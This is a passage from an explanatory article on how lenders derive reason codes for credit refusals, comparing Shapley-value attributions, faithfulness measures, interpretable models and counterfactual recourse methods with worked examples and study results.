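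| Factor | Share in log-odds | Share in percentage points of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 26.4 |
| High card utilization | 2 | 26.4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 24.4 |
| Many recent inquiries | 2.5 | 19.6 |

When contributions are measured in probability, short history and high utilization come first, and the two-reason notice no longer mentions the delinquency or the inquiries. This happens because an extra risk point barely changes the probability when the score is low, but changes it a lot near the middle of the range. The joint 4 points are added only once short history and high utilization are both switched on. By then the delinquency or the inquiries have often raised the score already, so those 4 points have a larger effect.

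### Grouping related inputs

Machine learning models often contain many versions of the same measurement. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant with late payments on bank cards and store cards, each counted over 30 days and over 90 days. Those four inputs have the largest Shapley values, at 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. Two measures of utilization get 0.1 each, as do her unsecured debt and a recent bankruptcy. If the lender listed the top four inputs separately, all four reasons would be about late card payments. Most lenders appear to calculate a value for each input and then add up the values that belong to the same reason. Late payments then total 0.7 and utilization 0.2, which leaves room among the four reasons for the debt and the bankruptcy.

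The online lender Upstart describes a similar procedure in *How AI generates more accurate and explainable Adverse Action Notices*. The company says it adds up the SHAP values within predefined groups of similar inputs and ranks the groups by how much they counted against the applicant.

FinRegLab considers it valid to add the Shapley values within a group because they keep their meaning when summed. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the sum does not generally equal the value the group would get if the lender treated it as one factor. These claims are compatible because the sums still account for the whole score difference, even though they can divide it among the groups differently than the single-factor method would.

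Suppose the small model instead measures utilization twice, once today and once as a six-month average, and adds the 4 points only if both readings are high and the history is short. Each of these three inputs then gets 4/3 points. Adding the two utilization readings gives about 2.67, more than the 2.5 for inquiries, so a two-reason notice names delinquency and utilization. If the lender switches both readings together as one factor, utilization and short history get 2 points each, and the notice names delinquency and inquiries.

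The discrepancy may be small in practice. For a second applicant in Nair and colleagues' demonstration, the values for three measures of overdue payments added up to 4.546, while the value for the group as a whole was 4.476. Overdue payments were the main reason either way. Some lenders use Owen values, a variant of Shapley values that considers only orders in which a group's members are added consecutively. The members' values then add up to the group's.

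When a lender groups balance, limit and utilization, it cannot tell from a large value for the group which of the three to name. Broad groups can also hide what the model is doing. FinRegLab warns that correlation alone does not justify combining two inputs. Some lenders avoid ratios such as debt to income, partly because the two numbers may come from different sources and an applicant would have to correct them separately.

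### How many reasons, and in what words

Lenders typically list the top four or five reasons. The applicant in the small model has four problems, so a list of four would show them all and the ranking would hardly matter. Real models have many more inputs, so a list that short usually leaves out some of an applicant's problems.

Before giving "utilization too high" as a reason, the lender needs to know that high utilization hurt this applicant's score. In some models, very low card use also counts as a risk, so the phrase would be false for someone who rarely uses her cards. Upstart describes a check that compares an applicant's actual values with the proposed phrase and picks a different phrase if they conflict. It also distinguishes a bad value from a missing one. Someone who did not report her savings would be told that the lender lacked that information, rather than that she had saved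 too little.

A lender can instead build the model so that an input's effect on risk never changes direction. Nair and colleagues applied this restriction to six of their ten inputs. The restricted network ranked new applicants slightly better than an unrestricted one, scoring 0.797 against 0.787 on a measure where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. The comparison used one simulated dataset, and FinRegLab cautions that such a restriction can make a model less accurate when both too little and too much of something signal risk.

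The phrase can be technical or plain. *ReasonCode*, a lookup tool from the credit scoring company VantageScore, lists "Balances on accts too high compared to credit limits and loan amounts", with a longer explanation underneath. FinRegLab found that some lenders prefer wording such as "You are using too much of your available credit". Upstart says on its page that a language model drafts new phrases and a person revises them, a step the company planned to introduce by the end of 2024.

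A more detailed reason can be less helpful. If a lender cites "90-day delinquencies on mortgage loans", an applicant who has never missed a mortgage payment can spot the error at once. But FinRegLab notes that the same wording might lead another applicant to prioritize her mortgage over her other debts, even though serious delinquencies on those would probably hurt her score just as much. Some lenders therefore write "recent delinquencies on credit accounts", which makes errors harder to spot but gives a better idea of what the model penalizes.

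## Do reason codes name what drove the score?

The applicant in the small model has 9.5 risk points, and the lender refuses anyone with more than 6. Baseline Shapley, which here compares her with someone who has none of her four problems, selects the delinquency and the recent inquiries for her two-reason notice. If the delinquency were a mistake and the credit bureau deleted it, her score would fall to 6.5 and the lender would refuse her again. Deleting the inquiries instead would leave her at 7. The notice does not mention her high card utilization, but if that were the mistake, correcting it would lower her score by 4 points to 5.5 and get her the card.

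Shanklin and colleagues use this example to question how Shapley values rank reasons. The method splits the 4 points between her short history and her high utilization, so an error in her reported utilization could decide the application, and the notice would give her no reason to check for it.

The lender could instead rank each factor by how far the score would fall if that factor alone changed. Shanklin and colleagues do not accept this as a general rule either. Suppose the model added the 4 points for a short history *or* high utilization, rather than only for the two together. Paying down her cards would not lower the score, because her short history would still add the 4 points, and a longer history would not lower it while her utilization stayed high. Ranking by single changes would give both factors zero, so the notice would omit the largest penalty in the model.

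### The same refusal with a different reference

The Shapley values also depend on the reference. The lender would approve every reference in this table:

| Problems the reference has | Reference's score | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
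| Short history, delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the approved applicant also has a short history, so history cannot explain why the two scores differ. Utilization therefore gets all 4 points and is listed first in the notice, followed by the delinquency. In the third row, the notice lists the short history and the high utilization, the two factors that the first notice left out. The model and the applicant's file are the same throughout, and every number is a correct Shapley value.

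The lower rows matter because the first example method in the official comments compares a refused applicant with people at or slightly above the passing mark. In the small model, 5.5 is the highest score the lender approves, and everyone with that score has a delinquency and many inquiries. A lender that followed this example closely would therefore never give those two problems as reasons for refusing this applicant.

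Sudjianto and Burakov found the same effect in a simulation they published in October 2026. They generated five sets of 300,000 credit records, trained a tree model on part of each set and refused the riskiest 20 percent of applicants. For 400 refused applicants in each set, they calculated the reasons twice, each time comparing the applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. They chose the 50 at random the first time, and the second time they chose those whom the model's trees sorted most like the applicant. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of these applicants. The most common change, for 11 percent, was from delinquency to revolving credit, a factor that combines card balance, limit and utilization. Another 5 percent changed in the opposite direction.

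Errors in the trained model mattered much less. Sudjianto and Burakov had written the formula that determined who defaulted, so they could replace the trained model with it and keep the same references. The leading reason stayed the same for 93.2 percent of applicants.

One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53 percent of a $30,809 card limit. The figures below are in log-odds.

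| | Random narrow passers | Most similar narrow passers |
|---|---|---|
| Share with any account 30 or more days overdue | 54% | 100% |
| Average utilization | 53% | 27% |
| Points assigned to delinquency | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Points assigned to revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Points assigned to age of accounts | 0.40 | 0.00 |

The random group used as much of their credit as she did but had fewer late payments, so delinquency came first. Everyone in the similar group had been late too, but they used about half as much of their credit, so revolving credit came first. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

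The last row is odd in a different way. Her oldest account was more than 24 years old, and the model counted that age against her. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately made younger files less risky at high utilization, and the random group's files were much younger than hers. A two-reason letter based on that group would cite delinquency and length of credit history. The second reason would be faithful to the model, and the rules don't require the lender to say in which direction it counted, but it would mislead her because she would naturally take it to mean that her accounts were too new.

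### Measuring faithfulness

A lender could try to settle the matter by measuring which notice is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues discuss three measures from earlier research, which they write as formulas. In words:

- **Infidelity** treats an attribution as a set of predictions. Change some inputs, use the attribution to predict how much the score should change, and subtract the actual change. Infidelity is the average of the squared errors over many such changes, so lower is better.
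- **Sufficiency** is the score of the full file minus the score when only the named factors remain. A low number is better, because it means the named factors nearly produce the score on their own.
- **Comprehensiveness** is the score of the full file minus the score after someone removes the named factors. A high number is better, because it means the score depended on them.

The small model is enough to show the trouble. Scores here are in risk points, and "removing" a problem means replacing the person's value with that of someone who doesn't have the problem.

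| Factors on the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |
| High utilization and delinquency | 6.5 | 7 |
| Short history and high utilization | 5.5 | 4 |

The notice that names the delinquency and the inquiries is better by the sufficiency measure, because those two factors produce 5.5 of the 9.5 points on their own. Comprehensiveness instead ranks utilization and the delinquency highest, since removing them eliminates 7 points. The loss is that large because the short history adds no points without utilization.

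Choosing the attribution with the lowest infidelity produces the remaining notice if the test changes one factor at a time. In that test, the score falls by 4 points for the short history, 4 for utilization, 3 for the delinquency and 2.5 for the inquiries. An attribution with those numbers has an infidelity of zero, and its two largest entries are the short history and utilization. The Shapley values are off by 2 points on two of the factors, so their infidelity is 2. But the attribution with zero infidelity adds up to 13.5 points, 4 more than the applicant has. If the test changed all four factors at once, the Shapley values would predict the fall exactly and the other attribution would be wrong by 4 points. A lender that chose infidelity as its measure would therefore still have to decide which changes to test.

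Shanklin and colleagues prove that the disagreement is possible with a different model, which has four inputs and a score that never falls when an input is switched on. They compare three explanations of one output:

| | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First explanation | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| Second explanation | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
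| Third explanation | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different explanation first, so even an auditor who ran all three tests perfectly could not use them to identify a single best explanation.

Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct eight published measures and find that they differ in the claim they test, the altered files they use, and the way they combine the results. In their view, better measurement would not help, because a phrase like "short credit history" does not settle which claim the lender is making. They think those choices have to be justified by how the explanation will be used. This seems right for credit notices, where a list of factors with no numbers or verbs leaves the claim especially vague.

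### What the credit setting decides

Shanklin and colleagues apply this idea to Nair and colleagues' procedure and conclude that the purpose of a credit notice justifies some references better than others. A notice explains why the lender refused someone rather than approving her, so it should compare her with the standard for approval. The first example in the official comments makes this comparison, and a reference near the cutoff also shows an applicant where she fell short of qualifying. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their demonstration used a much more favorable profile, at the 75th percentile of every input.

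This argument rules out some comparisons but doesn't settle which one to use. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, both comparison groups consisted of people who had narrowly passed, yet switching between them changed the leading reason for almost a third of the refused applicants. A lender still has to decide whether to compare an applicant with narrow passers in general or with those who resemble her. Comparing her with similar people makes it easier to see what would have changed the decision, but it can hide her most serious problem, because they may share it.

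Shanklin and colleagues do not settle how to treat combined effects. Dividing the 4 points between a short history and high utilization avoids counting the same points twice. That supports the Shapley ranking if "principal reasons" are the factors responsible for the largest shares of the score difference. The rules do not define them that way, and a notice doesn't report shares anyway. A notice that draws attention to utilization would be more useful to an applicant who wants to find errors or improve her file. But the either-or penalty shows that ranking by single corrections can also hide something important. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that a lender using the Shapley ranking needs to justify using shares to decide which reasons appear.

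### Different models with the same attribution

The two versions of the small model also show that an attribution can leave out how factors combine. One adds 4 points when a short history and high utilization occur together, and the other adds them when either occurs. Compared with someone who has no problems, the applicant gets Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 from both versions, so the attribution can't show which one was used to refuse her. Yet paying down her cards would remove 4 points in the first version and none in the second.

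SHAP and Integrated Gradients both divide the whole score difference among the inputs. When models are added together, both also give each input the sum of its shares in the separate models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a limit on all methods with these two properties. If the class of possible models is flexible enough, a person who uses such a method to infer how the model would respond to a change in an input may do no better than random guessing.

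The theorems concern what an attribution can guarantee, so SHAP could still work well on a particular credit model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the exact question and then running the model to answer it. A lender that wants to know whether lower utilization would have led to an approval can lower that figure in the applicant's file and score the file again.

### Tests on credit card models

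*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested explanation tools on four models that predict default. FinRegLab ran the study with researchers at Stanford, who knew of no other independent public evaluation of such tools for consumer lending rules. They trained the models on a national credit bureau's records of people who had applied for credit cards in 2011 and 2012. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 inputs each, while a set of decision trees and a larger neural network used 652.

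The researchers then took 3,000 applicants whose default risk the tree model put above 10 percent, and treated them as refused. Each tool had to name the four inputs that counted most against each applicant. Five companies submitted answers from their own tools, and the researchers added four open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

The researchers checked the answers in two ways. First, they looked for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named inputs. If the model would approve that person, something other than the four inputs must have mattered to the refusal. Second, they changed the four inputs in directions that should reduce risk and measured how far the predicted default rate fell. For comparison, they repeated both tests with four randomly chosen inputs.

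| Model and source of the four inputs | Similar applicants the model would approve | Average change in predicted default rate, in percentage points | Refused applicants approved after the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 652 inputs, SHAP | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| 652 inputs, LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| 652 inputs, random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression, SHAP | 9% | −7 | 9% |
| Logistic regression, LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
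| Logistic regression, random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

The SHAP rows cover the four tools that picked the inputs with the largest positive values, those that most raised the applicant's risk. These tools did far better than chance on the complicated models. LIME was only slightly better than chance at finding similar applicants whom the model would also refuse, and changing the inputs it named made the average prediction slightly worse.

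Two other SHAP tools picked the largest values, whether positive or negative. A spotless payment record could therefore be listed as a reason for refusal because it strongly affected the score, even though it did so in the applicant's favor. On the complicated models, these tools did worse than the other SHAP tools, and for one of them the share of similar applicants approved reached 24 percent. A lender using a good method can still get poor reasons because of how it sorts the results.

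On the logistic regression, the better method depended on the test. SHAP did better at finding similar applicants whom the model would refuse, while changing the inputs LIME named reduced the predicted risk more. The first test holds the named inputs fixed and lets everything else vary, much as sufficiency does. The second changes the named inputs, as comprehensiveness does. This looks like the disagreement that Shanklin and colleagues describe, with real credit records and commercial tools.

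Blattner and colleagues could compare tools with one another and with chance, but they couldn't establish that a tool had found the four most important inputs, because nobody knew the true reasons for any refusal. The credit bureau also required them to hide some input names from the companies, so the study did not test the later step of turning inputs into the phrases that applicants read.

### When tools name different inputs

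Blattner and colleagues also compared the four inputs that each tool listed for the same refusal by the same model. On the logistic regression, pairs of SHAP tools had 2.4 inputs in common on average. On the complicated models, pairs of the better SHAP tools had 1.8 in common, and pairs of LIME tools had 0.3. Two applicants with identical files could therefore get substantially different lists from two lenders that used the same model but different respectable tools.

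Some of this disagreement is superficial. One tool might name the change in an applicant's total monthly balances and another the change in her store card balances. When the researchers sorted inputs into 14 broader categories, such as loan balance, credit utilization and severe delinquency, the better SHAP tools agreed on an average of 2.25 of the four. Blattner and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement between good tools disappears after grouping or after allowing for statistical association. The inputs the tools named had an average correlation of 0.45, compared with 0.17 for random pairs. But nearly half of the categories still differed after grouping. Agreement rose to 3.1 only with four very broad groups based on loan type, such as "mortgage" or "credit card", which would make poor reasons.

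Correlation between inputs makes the idea of a single responsible input less clear. Sudjianto and Burakov give the extreme case of a file that records the same delinquency in two fields. Each field adds nothing once the other is known. A lender that credits each field with what it adds to the rest of the file would therefore give both no credit, even though the delinquency predicts default. Averaging each field's contribution over the two orders in which the lender could learn them would give each half the credit.

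Models with hundreds of inputs contain many milder cases. Blattner and colleagues changed the inputs most closely correlated with the named ones, and found that the inputs named by the better SHAP tools had larger effects every time. The inputs named by LIME had larger effects in 56 percent of comparisons on the complicated models. Even so, changing the four inputs named by the best tools got only 13 percent of applicants approved on average, partly because related inputs stayed the same. A real applicant who stopped missing payments would improve several inputs at once. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) therefore warns that treating one input in a group of related inputs as the only cause of the model's behavior is probably incomplete.

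The choice of model also changed the reasons. With the better SHAP tools, the tree model and the large neural network shared only 30 percent of their named inputs, although they were about equally accurate. The tools may not be at fault, because the models may have learned different patterns. The difference would trouble an applicant who wants to know what makes her risky in general, but a notice about one lender's decision should give the reasons that lender's model used.

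### Do lenders check?

FinRegLab's 2026 framework suggests that banks adapt the changed-input test to the grouped reasons they send applicants. For a sample of refused applicants, a bank would improve all the inputs behind each stated reason together and check whether the predicted risk fell as expected. This solves part of the correlation problem, since related inputs improve together.

But the test could miss an omitted reason. In the small model, correcting the delinquency lowers the score by 3 points and correcting the inquiries lowers it by 2.5, so the original notice would pass. The bank would find the 4 points from utilization only if it also tested factors not on the notice. Since the rules forbid leaving out a principal reason, a sensible check would include the factors that narrowly missed the list.

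In January 2025, the CFPB reported in its *Supervisory Highlights* that some auto lenders had not validated how they selected the reasons in their adverse action notices. The reasons may have been correct, but the lenders had no good evidence that they were, and applicants had no way to find out.

Blattner and colleagues note that in a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders to validate the accuracy of their explanation methods but did not specify how. A lender could therefore choose a test that its method happened to pass.

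### Models that people can read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organizations should build models people can understand directly rather than explain complicated ones after the fact. A separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, she says, because if it matched the original model everywhere, nobody would need the original.

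Her objection is strongest against surrogates such as LIME. It is weaker against Shapley values, which are computed from the production model itself. In the small model, the Shapley values contain no error, but they summarize a combined effect with two separate numbers.

One readable alternative is an additive model, which gives each input its own curve or column of points and adds up the results. A traditional scorecard is the simplest kind. Developers can also constrain the direction in which each input can move the score, as Nair and colleagues did, but the model may still combine its inputs in complicated ways.

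Rudin argues that readable models often match the accuracy of complicated ones when the data consist of well-defined fields, as credit files do. The evidence from lending is mixed. Blattner and colleagues measured how often a model ranks a person who later defaulted as riskier than one who did not. Logistic regression, the more readable model, did so 82.0 percent of the time and the tree model 87.1 percent. However, the regression used only 44 inputs and the tree model used 652, so readability alone does not explain the difference.

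The companies' own models suggest a smaller loss of accuracy. One company submitted a tree model with constraints on the direction of its inputs' effects, and another submitted a model with just 20 inputs, designed to be more transparent. Blattner and colleagues disguised which result belonged to which company, but all six company models scored between 0.844 and 0.871, so neither of these two could have scored more than 0.027 below the best. In Nair and colleagues' simulation, the constraints did not reduce accuracy. FinRegLab notes that when a constraint would hide a risk at the other extreme of an input's range, developers can sometimes add another input to capture it.

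Small average differences can still change individual decisions. Suppose the small model describes the true risks, and the lender replaces it with the best-fitting additive version from the previous section. That version starts everyone at −1 and adds 2 points each for a short history and high utilization, whether or not they occur together. An applicant with a short history, a delinquency and many inquiries, but low utilization, would rise from 5.5 to 6.5 points, and the lender would refuse her. An applicant with a short history, high utilization and a delinquency would fall from 7 to 6 points and get a card. The reasons would be easier to calculate, but the lender would make worse decisions.

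Lenders also have to choose reasons when they use readable models. An additive model has no combined effects to divide, but the lender must still choose a reference to measure against. The ordinary scorecard in the previous section gave one pair of reasons when the lender measured against the maximum and a different pair when it measured against the average.

Constraints on direction do even less to resolve the conflict. The small model already satisfies them, since none of the four problems ever lowers the risk, and it still produces all the conflicting notices above. Being able to see the combination itself helps more. A lender that can read the first row of the model could treat "high card utilization with a short credit history" as one factor worth 4 points and put it at the top of the notice. The applicant would then learn something true that she couldn't learn from either phrase alone,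 although the official comments give no example of a combined reason.

Companies with products to sell disagree about which approach is better. Equifax, one of the three large US credit bureaus, sells NeuroDecision, a neural network with constraints on the direction in which its inputs can move the score. Equifax says it offers the benefits of machine learning with reason codes that come from the model itself. Zest AI, which sells software for building credit models with hundreds of inputs, claims that such models let lenders assess more people accurately and still explain the results afterward.

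The published evidence does not settle the dispute. The 2021 comparison favored reasons taken directly from NeuroDecision over reasons from a simple proxy. Lenders have largely abandoned the proxy method, so the comparison shows little about current SHAP tools. Zest AI took part in Blattner and colleagues' study, but the results are disguised, so readers cannot tell how its tool performed. Equifax did not take part. Shanklin and colleagues left Zest AI's method out of their analysis because the company had published less detail about it than Nair and colleagues had about their own method.

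## Does a counterfactual explanation give the model's reasons?

A lender can explain a refusal by stating a change that would have reversed it, without dividing the score among factors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed that organizations give people such a counterfactual explanation for every automated decision. In their example, a lender turns down someone who earns £30,000 and tells the person that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

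Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. They argued that a counterfactual could do all three without requiring a loan applicant to understand the model's inner workings or the lender to reveal them. They borrowed the idea of a "closest possible world" from philosophy, meaning the situation that differs least from the actual one but produces a different outcome.

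### Finding the smallest change

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal weights until its outputs fit past cases. Wachter and colleagues find a counterfactual in nearly the same way, except that they leave the weights alone and adjust the applicant's file:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here *x* is the real file, *x′* is the altered one, *f*(*x′*) is the model's score for the altered file, and *y′* is the score the applicant needs. The squared term is a penalty for missing that score, and *d*(*x*, *x′*) is the distance between the two files. The number λ sets how much weight the penalty gets relative to the distance. The software raises λ in steps until the altered file scores close enough to *y′*, because with a low λ it could return a tiny change that leaves the applicant refused.

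For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

This measure adds up the changes across all fields, after dividing each by the field's median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical gap between a person's value and the median. If incomes typically differ from the median by $10,000 and lengths of employment by two years, a $5,000 raise and one more year in the job each add 0.5. Adding plain differences rather than squared ones tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few fields.

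The choice of distance matters a great deal. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade-point average (GPA) and their score on the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one white student, three distance measures produced these answers:

| | GPA | Exam score |
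|---|---|---|
| The student's actual record | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, adjusted for each field's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Differences divided by the MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A GPA of 8.4 is impossible, but the network would have given that record an average prediction. The search tended to change the GPA because its scale is much shorter than the exam's.

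This method needs adjusting for credit files. The formula divides by the MAD, which is normally zero for a yes-or-no fact such as a delinquency. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) instead count 1 for each such fact that changes. Their search and Wachter and colleagues' also follow the slope of the score, but a decision tree's score changes in jumps. In *Optimizing Recourse Under Predictive Multiplicity*, Jabbari (2026) writes a tree's yes-or-no questions into an optimization problem and uses a solver to search for the best answers.

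### Several true answers to one refusal

The small model needs no optimization because it has only 16 possible files. The applicant has 9.5 risk points, and the lender refuses anyone above 6.

| Change to her file | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low card utilization | 5.5 | Approved |
| Longer credit history | 5.5 | Approved |
| No delinquency | 6.5 | Refused |
| Few recent inquiries | 7 | Refused |
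| No delinquency and few inquiries | 4 | Approved |

A lender could tell her that it would have approved her if her card utilization had been low, even though the two-reason notice based on Baseline Shapley leaves utilization out. Both explanations are correct, because the notice lists the factors with the largest shares of her score, while the counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision.

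The counterfactual also contains information that the Shapley values lack. Her Shapley values are the same under this model and the version that adds the 4 points for a short history *or* high utilization, but the counterfactual is true only of the first.

A counterfactual explanation also takes account of the cutoff. If the lender refused everyone who scored above 5, lowering her utilization would no longer be enough to get her approved, although the model and her Shapley values would be unchanged. This is an advantage for someone who wants to know why the lender said no, rather than why her score was high.

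Mothilal and colleagues say that counterfactuals are "always truthful" about the model, unlike explanations that rely on an approximation of it. This is true in that the lender runs the model on the altered file and reports the result, but the result only shows what the model does with that one file. The table contains three changes that lead to approval and can't be made any smaller, each of which yields a true counterfactual: lower utilization, a longer history, or changes to both the delinquency and the inquiries.

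The distance measure determines which of the three the applicant hears about. If distance is the number of changed facts, utilization and history tie. If the lender treats a longer history as the hardest change, it will report utilization. If it considers the delinquency and inquiries together easier to fix than utilization, it will report those two, and the counterfactual will name the same factors as the notice. Even an honest lender has to choose a distance measure, because the model doesn't determine one.

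### Giving more than one option

Mothilal and colleagues' software, DiCE, returns several counterfactuals at once, so that the applicant can choose. For *k* altered files *c*₁, …, *c*ₖ, it minimizes

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{yloss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\mathrm{dist}(c_i,c_j)}$$

The first term penalizes files that the model would still refuse, and stops penalizing a file once it passes by a set margin. The second penalizes distance from the real file. The last term rewards variety, because the determinant of *K* is zero if two of the files are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart.

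Suppose the lender wants two options for the applicant in the small model and measures distance by counting the facts that differ. Lower utilization and a longer history are each one change away from her real file, and the determinant for that pair is 0.89. Replacing the longer history with an option that fixes both the delinquency and the inquiries raises the determinant to 0.94, but it also raises the average distance from 1 to 1.5. The more varied pair is chosen only if λ₂ is more than about ten times λ₁. The developer sets these weights and so still influences which options she sees, although a list of two or three leaves out much less than a single option does. Barocas and colleagues note that lenders have a reason to keep the list short, because enough counterfactuals would eventually reveal the model.

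### Would have changed it, or caused it?

Wachter and colleagues' full example begins with the statement that the lender refused the loan *because* the applicant's income was £30,000. This is a stronger claim than the counterfactual that follows it. In the small model, "You would have been approved with lower utilization" is true. "We refused you because of your utilization" is also true, but it leaves out the delinquency. Her high utilization would not have led to a refusal if she had had no delinquency and few inquiries.

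The omitted factor can be as serious as race, as the law school network shows. For the two Black students in the example, the closest counterfactuals included changing their race to white. Those for the white students left race unchanged, although the same network was using it. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that changes race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

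Barocas and colleagues see a related danger in searching for easy changes. A refusal might depend largely on something the applicant cannot change, even though a small adjustment elsewhere would have been enough to get her approved. She would hear about the adjustment and might wrongly conclude that the outcome had been under her control. A list of principal reasons would be better here because it can include factors she cannot change.

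Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as fooling an image classifier, where researchers look for the smallest alteration that changes the label. That alteration is often too faint for a person to see. It meets the definition of a counterfactual, but it would be a strange explanation of why the classifier labeled an image a dog. Credit data has fewer and more meaningful fields, so counterfactuals there are usually easier to interpret, though not always.

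A counterfactual therefore accurately describes what would have changed the decision, but it may give only some of the factors that counted against the applicant. A US lender that sent only a counterfactual would risk omitting a principal reason, which the official comments forbid. In the small model, the delinquency was worth 3 points, a third of her score, so it would be hard to argue that it was not a principal reason.

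### Files that no borrower has

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2020), in *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity*, give an example from a public credit dataset. The refused applicant had made three payments 30 to 59 days late and four more than 90 days late, and had no property loans. They compared three ways of searching for a counterfactual:

| Field | Actual file | Nearest-file search | Search limited to allowed values | Search among realistic files |
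|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments 30–59 days late | 3 | 2.77 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments 60–89 days late | 0 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| Payments over 90 days late | 4 | 4.08 | 4 | 0 |
| Property loans | 0 | −0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 2,700 | 2,699.92 | 2,700 | 2,753.82 |

Nobody can have −0.13 property loans. Limiting the search to allowed values avoids that problem, but the search then suggests one more on-time payment in one category and two more late payments in a worse one. This is bad advice, but it may still be faithful to the model, because a search for the smallest change would be unlikely to add late payments unless the model counted them in the applicant's favor. That is useful for a developer to know, though an applicant can't act on it.

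A method that learns what real files look like and then searches among realistic ones gives sensible advice, but here it requires the applicant to have no late payments at all, which could take years. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that, for a fixed model, requiring realistic files never makes the smallest change smaller. They present these files as an illustration and mention that the same patterns recur, but they do not report how often.

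### From a changed file to a changed life

Even a realistic counterfactual describes changes to an applicant's file, which the applicant has to bring about by acting in the world. Barocas and colleagues identify four assumptions people make when they treat an explanation as useful advice.

They first question whether a change in the data corresponds to an action. It doesn't when the applicant takes a better-paid job, because she also resets her length of employment. If she instead waits for a raise at her present job, her length of employment grows in the meantime, so a smaller raise than the lender stated may be enough. In both cases, it would be wrong to treat each field as if it could change alone.

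The next assumption is that the training data can put different fields on a common scale. With the MADs above, $5,000 counts the same as one year in a job. At a lender whose customers' incomes vary twice as much, $10,000 would count the same as a year. Suppose an applicant could qualify at either lender with $8,000 more income or one more year in her job. The first lender would tell her to wait a year and the second to earn more, even if they used identical models. Neither calculation accounts for how hard each change would be for her.

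Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a new job for its health insurance won't stay in her current one to improve her credit score, and someone else may want a higher income for many reasons besides credit.

Barocas and colleagues list three properties that people expect of the model: it stays the same, increasing a favorable feature always helps, and the outcome is yes or no. Without the second property, an applicant who exceeds the suggested change can be rejected, because a model might favor people with two to four years in a job over those with five. The third fails whenever lenders offer different interest rates. A counterfactual that leads to an expensive loan may not help an applicant who would accept only a cheap one, and the lender chooses which loan to use as the target.

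### Recourse with causes included

*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) addresses the problem of fields that affect one another. Recourse is a change the person could make to get a better decision. The paper proposes searching for the action that takes the least effort, rather than the file most similar to the person's own.

In their example, a lender approves people whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives her $200,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a $25,000 raise or another $5,000 in savings. But suppose people in her position save 30 percent of their salary. The calculation then has three steps:

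1. Work out what is particular to her. Thirty percent of her salary is $22,500, so $2,500 of her balance comes from elsewhere.
2. Apply the action, here a $10,000 raise.
3. Recalculate whatever depends on it. Her balance becomes 30 percent of $85,000 plus the same $2,500, or $28,000.

A raise of $10,000 is enough, because it brings her total to $85,000 plus $140,000, or exactly $225,000. A lender that reported the nearest files would have asked her to do more than she needed to.

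Karimi and colleagues tried this on a German credit dataset. For a 32-year-old man who wanted to borrow $1,938 over 24 months, the nearest counterfactual was to be six years older. The causal method recommended waiting one year and borrowing $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. Across 50 refused applicants, actions taken from the nearest counterfactual required 39 percent more change on average than the causal ones for a logistic regression, and 65 percent more for a decision tree. The study calculated this change with a formula based on how far each field moves, and did not measure people's actual effort.

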